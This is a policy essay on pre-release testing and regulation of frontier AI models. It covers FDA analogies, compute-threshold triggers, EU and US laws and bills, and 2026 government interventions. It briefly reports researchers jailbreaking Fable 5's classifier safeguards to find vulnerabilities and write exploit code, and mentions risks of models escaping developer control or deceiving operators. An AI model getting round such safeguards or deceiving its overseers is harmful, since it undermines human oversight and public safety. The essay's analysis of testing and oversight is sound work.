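Parker Rogers made a better comparison in *Regulating the Innovators* by studying types of device that the FDA moved to a less demanding category. More new products and companies appeared, and injuries and deaths from defective devices didn't measurably rise. When devices moved out of the most demanding category, harm may even have fallen, perhaps because their makers lost some protection from lawsuits. However, the FDA presumably chose to move types it already understood well, so the result supports reducing tests for familiar products but provides little evidence about new ones.

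Small changes can also add up. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) studied a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared without a clinical trial and that its maker recalled in 2010. They traced the chain of similarity claims behind the implant through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain included designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

A regulator that exempts minor updates to AI models could make the same mistake. If each of ten updates raised a model's risk by 20%, no single update would look alarming, but the tenth version would be about six times as risky as the original. The regulator should compare each update with the last version that someone fully evaluated, not just with the version before it.

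The FDA also regulates software that changes after approval. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application. This could work well for routine AI updates, but it is much less useful when a new training run gives a model abilities that nobody predicted.

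### Testing every new drug

The 1938 US drug law, which followed the sulfanilamide deaths, required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But as *Certified Safe* explains, the law gave the FDA only 60 days to object, and if the agency did nothing, the company could sell the drug. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the US market largely by asking for more data each time the deadline approached. In 1962, Congress gave the agency more time, required evidence that drugs worked, and made companies wait for FDA approval before selling them.

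The American AI Security Act resembles the 1938 law more than the 1962 one, because a missed deadline would again allow the release.

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to the law. He found little evidence that most of the missing drugs would have been useless. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

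Critics replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that a count of new drugs gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a breakthrough. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't adopt the same law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have followed Britain, its stricter rules roughly halved the productivity of research. That is a large effect, but it accounts for much less than the whole decline.

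Later research suggests that the speed of review matters a great deal. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. That upper limit leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Still, hiring more reviewers seems to have been a much better way to reduce delay than lowering the standard of evidence would have been.

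Review deadlines may have caused problems of their own. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to receive serious safety warnings later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the pattern may reflect harder cases taking longer to review. But the finding is a reason for caution about a 30-day limit on AI evaluations, especially if evaluators spend much of that time getting access to the model.

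Even long trials miss dangers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later received a serious new warning or safety notice or, in three cases, were withdrawn. Trials can miss such problems because a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect up to about one patient in 1,000. The FDA can add a warning or stop sales when a problem appears, but an AI regulator loses that option once a developer publishes a model's weights.

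### Whether to copy approval for AI

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval system for AI that draws mainly on the certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer could release the model only after it met every requirement, and the regulator would set conditions on the model's use.

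The proposal's most important improvement on drug approval is that it starts before training. A developer can use a dangerous model internally, or thieves can steal it, before anyone applies to release it. Thieves could run the model with only computers, whereas they would need a factory to make a drug from a stolen formula.

*Certified Safe* argues that approval would be practical because few developers can afford to train such models and most of them follow a similar process. It also cites aviation's record of only two deaths on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2024, when airlines made millions of flights a year. Certification contributed to that record, but so did pilots, air traffic control and accident investigations. In January 2025, 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, and the collision had little to do with how regulators certified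 the airliner.

The history of chemical regulation strongly supports one part of the proposal. Regulators got far more information when companies had to supply it than when regulators had to justify each request. REACH shows that regulators must also check the information and be able to stop a company that submits poor data.

AI tests may not be good enough to decide every release. Drug trials can measure whether patients recover or die, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments to check each one. It also acknowledges that a threshold based on computation may cover many harmless models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) point out that the product is hard to define when many companies modify and combine models, and that the possible harms are much less well understood than those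 of a drug. They don't reject approval altogether, but think regulators should first learn from other rules and from better evaluations.

Peltzman's objection applies only partly to AI. Drug trials can cost more than a minor drug will ever earn, whereas the main drawback of testing a leading AI model is delay. But requiring approval for every update could delay a product that changes every few weeks far more than a single review delays a drug.

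How long an approval system delays products also depends on its staffing. If an AI regulator missed its deadlines as often as EPA has, drug-style approval would hold back safe models until the backlog cleared. Under the American AI Security Act, the same staff shortage would let developers release models before anyone had finished examining them.

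## Which models current laws single out for testing

An AI regulator with too few staff to examine every model needs a trigger that selects which ones to test. Because the trigger sorts models before anyone has tested them, it is itself a crude test that can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones.

### A trigger in an invented case

Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, and the regulator can see only how much computation went into training each one. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, those trained with 10^25 to 10^26 have a 3% chance, and larger ones have a 10% chance. The test, the benefit and the loss are the same as in the earlier worked example, where testing becomes better than untested release once the prior probability of danger passes about 2.1%.

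| Training computation | Models | Dangerous models | Gain from testing each one instead of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | 900 | 4.5 | −11.35 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 80 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Above 10^26 | 20 | 2 | 58 |

The trigger should be 10^25, because both upper bands are inside the testing range and the lowest isn't. Setting it at 10^26 would lose 6.9 for each model in the middle band, or 552 a year. Testing every model would be much worse, because the regulator would gain 1,712 on the larger models but lose 10,215 on the small ones.

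Even the best trigger misses about half of the dangerous models. The regulator would have to test 900 small models to look for the rest. It would catch 3.6 more dangerous models but also refuse about 90 safe ones. When each small model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, even a free test wouldn't be worth running, because the losses from false alarms alone would exceed the losses the test prevented.

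Which models the regulator should test depends on how much loss a dangerous release would cause. If that loss were ten times larger, the regulator should test the small models too, and refuse the largest ones without testing them.

### When small models become riskier

If the risk of the small models rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, testing each of them would gain 3.25, and the regulator should test every model. Such a rise is plausible because developers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. If the danger came with the ability, the trigger would have to fall tenfold over that time to still cover the models that have it.

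But the loss L in the decision rule includes only the danger a release adds. By the time a small model can do something dangerous, larger models have been able to do it for a while, and attackers may already have access to one. At a 3% risk, the test is worth requiring only if a dangerous release adds a loss of more than about 613, compared with 900 in the example. So the trigger should fall if the earlier models stayed behind their developers' safeguards, but it might have to rise if anyone could download them.

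Legislators can set the trigger for testing at a fixed amount of training compute or relative to the largest models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. A trigger set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 models a year. A relative trigger keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it can exempt a dangerous model just because a competitor trained a bigger one.

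### The rules in force

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test scores, number of users and other criteria. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

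The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to make the case. The developer has to show that a model above the threshold is an exception, while the Commission has to find a reason to act on a model below it.

This exception is a sensible way to use what developers know, because they must provide evidence instead of opinions. It would work best for a model that took a lot of computation to train but is no longer unusually capable. GPT-4, for example, was released in 2023 and took more than 10^25 operations to train by most estimates, but people can now download better models for free. For a new leading model, the most convincing evidence would be the evaluation itself, so the exception would spare the developer very little testing.

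Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement depends on how people use the service, not on computation. This suits a government worried about what a chatbot tells millions of people, but it would miss a model that only a few skilled hackers use.

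California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, according to Center Forward (2026). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* notes that even the EU doesn't require developers to make their safety protocols public.

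SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests or let California block a model's release. A large developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, but the developer chooses which tests to promise. This design is reasonable if developers already know their models' risks and the public doesn't. It is weaker if developers don't know the risks either, because a developer could promise few tests and still comply.

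Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53's approach as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They warn that acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 relies on companies' expertise and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. But Singer and colleagues list basic choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

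The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's legislature passed its own frontier model bill, SB 315, in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the California, New York and Illinois measures with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks and carry them out. That consensus does not yet include government testing of models before release.

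US federal policy provides for singling out certain models but does not require testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies would also set the level of this ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

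In practice, the government may have more influence than that suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) says a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It also reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

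### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the following bills. Those that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Which models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 10, now before two House committees | Covered foundation models, under Commerce Department regulations | NSA review before release |
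| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, since revised by one of its two lead sponsors | Models of large frontier developers | Evaluations by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Government tests before release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff | Advanced AI models | Approval before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23, now before the House Homeland Security Committee | Over $100 million of training computation and $500 million in revenue | Ability to shut the system down |

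The American AI Security Act would also require a new review after a substantial modification to a model. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The SAFE AI Act is based on the same reasoning and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead leave testing to independent verification organisations.

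FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, it would have applied roughly to developers with models above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue, and required audits twice a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. If CAISI spent all of that on the 14 to 16 models a year that a relative trigger would catch, it would have more than $6 million for each.

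Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas the original would have blocked new state obligations on audits and disclosure. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

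Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills. It would let CAISI block releases and also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. They think its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that reaching the same performance would by then take only about a fifth of the computation. Any compute threshold in the final law might therefore already be out of date.

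Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks and have outside evaluators review them regularly. The bill would require many tests but block very few models, because the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable risk of the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

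The Senate has not agreed on the text of an AI safety bill. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, though a company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters. The bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", a criterion no one could apply yet. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

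Senator Maria Cantwell, who took no part in those talks, published a separate framework on October 7. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models, and the government and private organisations would test them continuously. Systems would get closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. The framework contains no legal text either. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who suggested that national security experts test for weapons risks and private testers check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

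Cantwell may soon have more influence, since Democrats won both houses in November and she is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects a push for frontier safety laws but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### How well training computation sorts models

Training computation predicts a model's general ability fairly well and its specific abilities much less well. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average for the overall score on a large set of tasks, but by 18 points for individual tasks. A regulator worried about one particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen,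 needs to predict a specific ability, which is harder.

The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows quickly. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Many of the computation figures behind these counts are estimates, because developers often don't publish them.

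More computation doesn't always mean a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra training after the main run than from a larger main run. A trigger set between the two amounts of computation would have required a test of GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern of newer models using more computation, so this kind of error may be only occasional.

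DeepSeek's R1 is a more serious example. When the Chinese company released it in January 2025, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Training computation is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter for each word fragment in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for the model underlying R1, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

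Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, makes this problem worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which DeepSeek had generated with its large models. One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by large-scale trial and error, it solved 47%. The amount of computation used to train a small model can therefore be a very poor guide to its abilities if a better model taught it.

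Suppose 45 of the 900 small models in the invented case learned from a much larger model and carry a 6% risk, which leaves about 0.2% for the others. Testing those 45 would be worth about 1,300 a year, not far below the 1,712 that the compute trigger is worth. The original RAISE Act tried to cover such distilled models, but only if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million and the larger model met the main threshold of 10^26 operations. R1 was far below that threshold, so the Act would not have covered the models that learned from it.

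Users can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each task. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, found that with several techniques, using 10 to 100 times more computation on each task could replace a tenfold increase in training computation. This probably applies to dangerous tasks too, since models on AISI's cyber ranges kept improving with larger token budgets. A law that counts only training computation doesn't count the computation used on each task.

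In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights lagged the leading models by about three months on average. If a regulator refuses to approve a closed model but exempts from testing an open one that reaches the same level with less computation, it may have delayed the danger by only a few months. In that case, testing the closed model prevents a much smaller loss than it appears to.

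Computation is still useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can partly check it. That seems right for the largest models, which have the highest risk in the invented case and are the hardest to hide, but a regulator needs something else for smaller models.

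A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. In the earlier example where a release earns 40, a developer with a 3% model expects to earn only about 30 if it has to take the test. It would give up almost a quarter of its profit to stay below the threshold, perhaps by replacing part of its training run with distillation.

### Other triggers

Revenue is easy to check, but it is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for tests than of its models' capabilities. A start-up could train an extremely capable model with investors' money before selling anything. Under SB 53, such a company would still have to publish some information and report incidents, but would avoid the heaviest duties. Anthropic's proposed framework would address this by also covering companies that train very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

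Revenue is an even worse trigger for tests before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Kill Switch Act would cover a company offering a system to others only if the company had earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. An unreleased system can't meet this condition. That is less of a problem for the Act, which is about shutting down systems already in use.

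The same bill measures training by its cost in dollars at US cloud prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the bill's $100 million threshold would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, it would buy twice as many. As chips became cheaper, developers could therefore use more computation before reaching the threshold, while better methods reduced the computation needed for a dangerous ability.

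A trigger based on measured capability avoids these problems because it depends on what the model can do. It is in effect a short test that determines which models must take the full one. Suppose the short test costs 0.5, catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. If the regulator gave it to the 900 small models in the invented case, each flagged model would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, which is well inside the testing range. Giving only the flagged models the full test would be worth nearly 1,800 a year, slightly more than the compute trigger for the larger models. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the short test flagged 20% of safe models, however, it would not be worth running.

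The classified benchmark in the June executive order is a trigger of this kind. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to score just below the limit, but they also can't be sure in advance whether the limit applies to them. The benchmark measures hacking ability, so it will miss a model that is weak at hacking but good at biology.

Regulators can also ask how similar a new model is to one already tested. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is easier to apply than the American AI Security Act's standard of "substantial modification". But a small amount of training can change a model's abilities a lot, as with distillation, and small changes can add up, as with medical devices.

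The simplest trigger for required testing is the developer's statement of whether its model is dangerous. This fails whenever the developer has a reason to lie or doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

| Trigger | What the regulator has to learn | Does it depend on the developer knowing its model's risk? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | How many operations the developer used | No | Distilled models and heavy use of computation after training |
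| Revenue | The company's accounts | No | New companies |
| Measured capability | The result of a short test | No, but the regulator needs access to the model | Dangers outside the short test |
| Similarity to a tested model | What the developer changed | Partly, if it has to judge which changes matter | Gradual change and unexpected effects |
| The developer's declaration | What the developer believes | Yes | Models whose developers are dishonest or overconfident |

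The first three triggers work even when neither the regulator nor the developer knows how safe a model is, which is a good reason to prefer them for new kinds of model. A regulator could test every model above a compute threshold, give smaller ones a short test, and accept a developer's claim that a model is similar to an earlier one only when the developer can document what it changed.

### Models that stay inside the company

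All of this depends on the regulator knowing that the model exists. A company can use a model internally for months to write software or do research, and during that time thieves could steal the model or it could cause harm by itself. The regulator may then lack the information it needs to establish its authority to request information, which is the circular problem that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes.

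A law that applies only to products doesn't address models that a regulator cannot observe. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

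Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act reaches a model that its developer never puts on the market. California's SB 53 is clearer because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to release the model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the state relies on the company to recognise that the law covers it and to find the danger in its own assessments. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

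Registration would greatly reduce the circular problem. Every developer would have to tell the regulator about any training run it expects to exceed a set amount of computation, either before the run starts or soon after. The developer would need to know only what it plans to train, which it almost certainly does, and not whether the model will be dangerous. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry for the largest models.

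President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's notification duty can also alert regulators to large training runs. It begins when a developer learns that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. New York has required developers to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News, but a register of companies is less useful than a register of large training runs.

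A simple calculation suggests that registration would be worth a lot. If the regulator in the invented case didn't know about a quarter of the 100 models above its trigger, and each of them mattered as much as a released model, it would lose about 428 a year. Requiring registration of all 100 would therefore be worthwhile even if it cost about 4 per model, almost as much as the test itself, and filling in a form should cost far less.

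Registration depends on honest reporting, but a developer that misreports its training run is easier to catch than one that understates its model's risk. A training run of this size uses thousands of chips for weeks, so regulators could compare the developer's report with its cloud provider's records, its chip purchases and its electricity use. These checks would be much less reliable for a developer that spread its training over several countries or relied heavily on distillation.

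## What developers and governments knew in the cases of 2026

A regulator could learn from a register of training runs that a model exists, but would still have to find out who, if anyone, knows how dangerous it is. Several cases from 2026 give some evidence about this. In some, the developer knew of a danger before the government did. In others, the developer found out weeks or months later that its model had broken into someone's computers, and in one case the victim knew of the attack first.

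### The US testing programme

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from the same day by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found it unclear what authority would let the president make vetting compulsory, and favoured voluntary tests through CAISI.

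By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Its announcement doesn't give figures for how many found a danger or how often the developer already knew about it. The first figure would help a regulator estimate how likely an untested model is to be dangerous, and the second would help it decide whether to ask developers for their results instead of running its own tests.

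Even if all 40 evaluations had found nothing, which CAISI has not claimed, they couldn't show that testing is unnecessary. If the test never missed a dangerous model, the upper limit on the share of such models that are dangerous would still be about 7% at 95% confidence. In the earlier worked example, testing becomes worthwhile when the prior probability that a model is dangerous is about 2.1%. It would take about 145 clean results to bring the upper limit below that.

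Outsiders may learn even less from later evaluations. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Officials can still read them, but nobody outside government can check whether its decisions follow from them.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. No law required this. Anthropic had learned of the danger from its own work and soon made it public. The company also stood to gain from the claim, since calling a model too dangerous to sell freely makes it sound very capable. But AISI's tests of Mythos Preview supported the claim.

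The next case was much less clear. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

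Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government believed this gave the model Mythos-level abilities. According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no details of the concern and officials had described the evidence only verbally, so for a short time Anthropic was trying to find out what the government knew.

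Once both sides had Amazon's report, they disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If that is right, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and its loss L in the decision rule, which counts only added danger, would be close to zero.

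The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* is more sceptical. It argues that Anthropic itself thought the version without strict safeguards was too risky for the public, so Fable could carry the same risk if people can easily get around its safeguards, and that governments do step in when other technologies pose risks of that size. Anthropic's comparison answers this concern for the jailbreak in the report. But it can't show that the next jailbreak will be equally harmless, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

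The government lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method over 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

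Test results seem to have had little influence on the original ban. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's later tests of the new classifier may have mattered more, since the government needed a reason to reverse its decision.

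A quick suspension can still be reasonable when a regulator hears that a model already in public use may be dangerous. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify. The key question was whether older models could do the same thing. Anthropic said on the first day that they could, and a government laboratory with access to those models could have checked this quickly.

The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is close to the added danger that the decision rule requires. Anthropic is drafting the full version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A regulator should be wary of leaving the scale to companies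 whose products it will grade, but even an imperfect scale would have narrowed the disagreement in June.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that they made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

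OpenAI believed that the model was below "Critical", the highest level of risk in its safety framework. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. So both OpenAI and the government had some information about the model. The government's trigger for acting appears to have been the model's resemblance to Mythos, which had already caused concern.

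On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI said officials supported a wider release soon unless further testing raised concerns. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran the additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

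Transformer nevertheless describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. Both accounts could be correct if CAISI ran the tests and other officials made the decision. The tests were useful, even though they didn't change the outcome, if a bad result would have kept the model off the market, but the 13 days achieved very little if officials had already decided to approve it. Outsiders can't tell which was the case without a published result or a stated release threshold.

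OpenAI complied but wrote in its announcement that government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government picking the customers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that this informal regime had no consistent rules.

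These objections are mostly about the lack of rules, and a good test doesn't remove them. By early August, the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers that take part may have seen it, but others can't know whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

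### Britain's access

AISI has no power to demand a model either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It also works closely with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable describe several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

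Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work. That may be true, but CAISI can run tests in classified settings and had to stop publishing its assessments in June. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies fixed without mentioning them.

AISI's access to new models was not secure. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, AISI hadn't tested it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official says in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that this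 had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the US government had tested it first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

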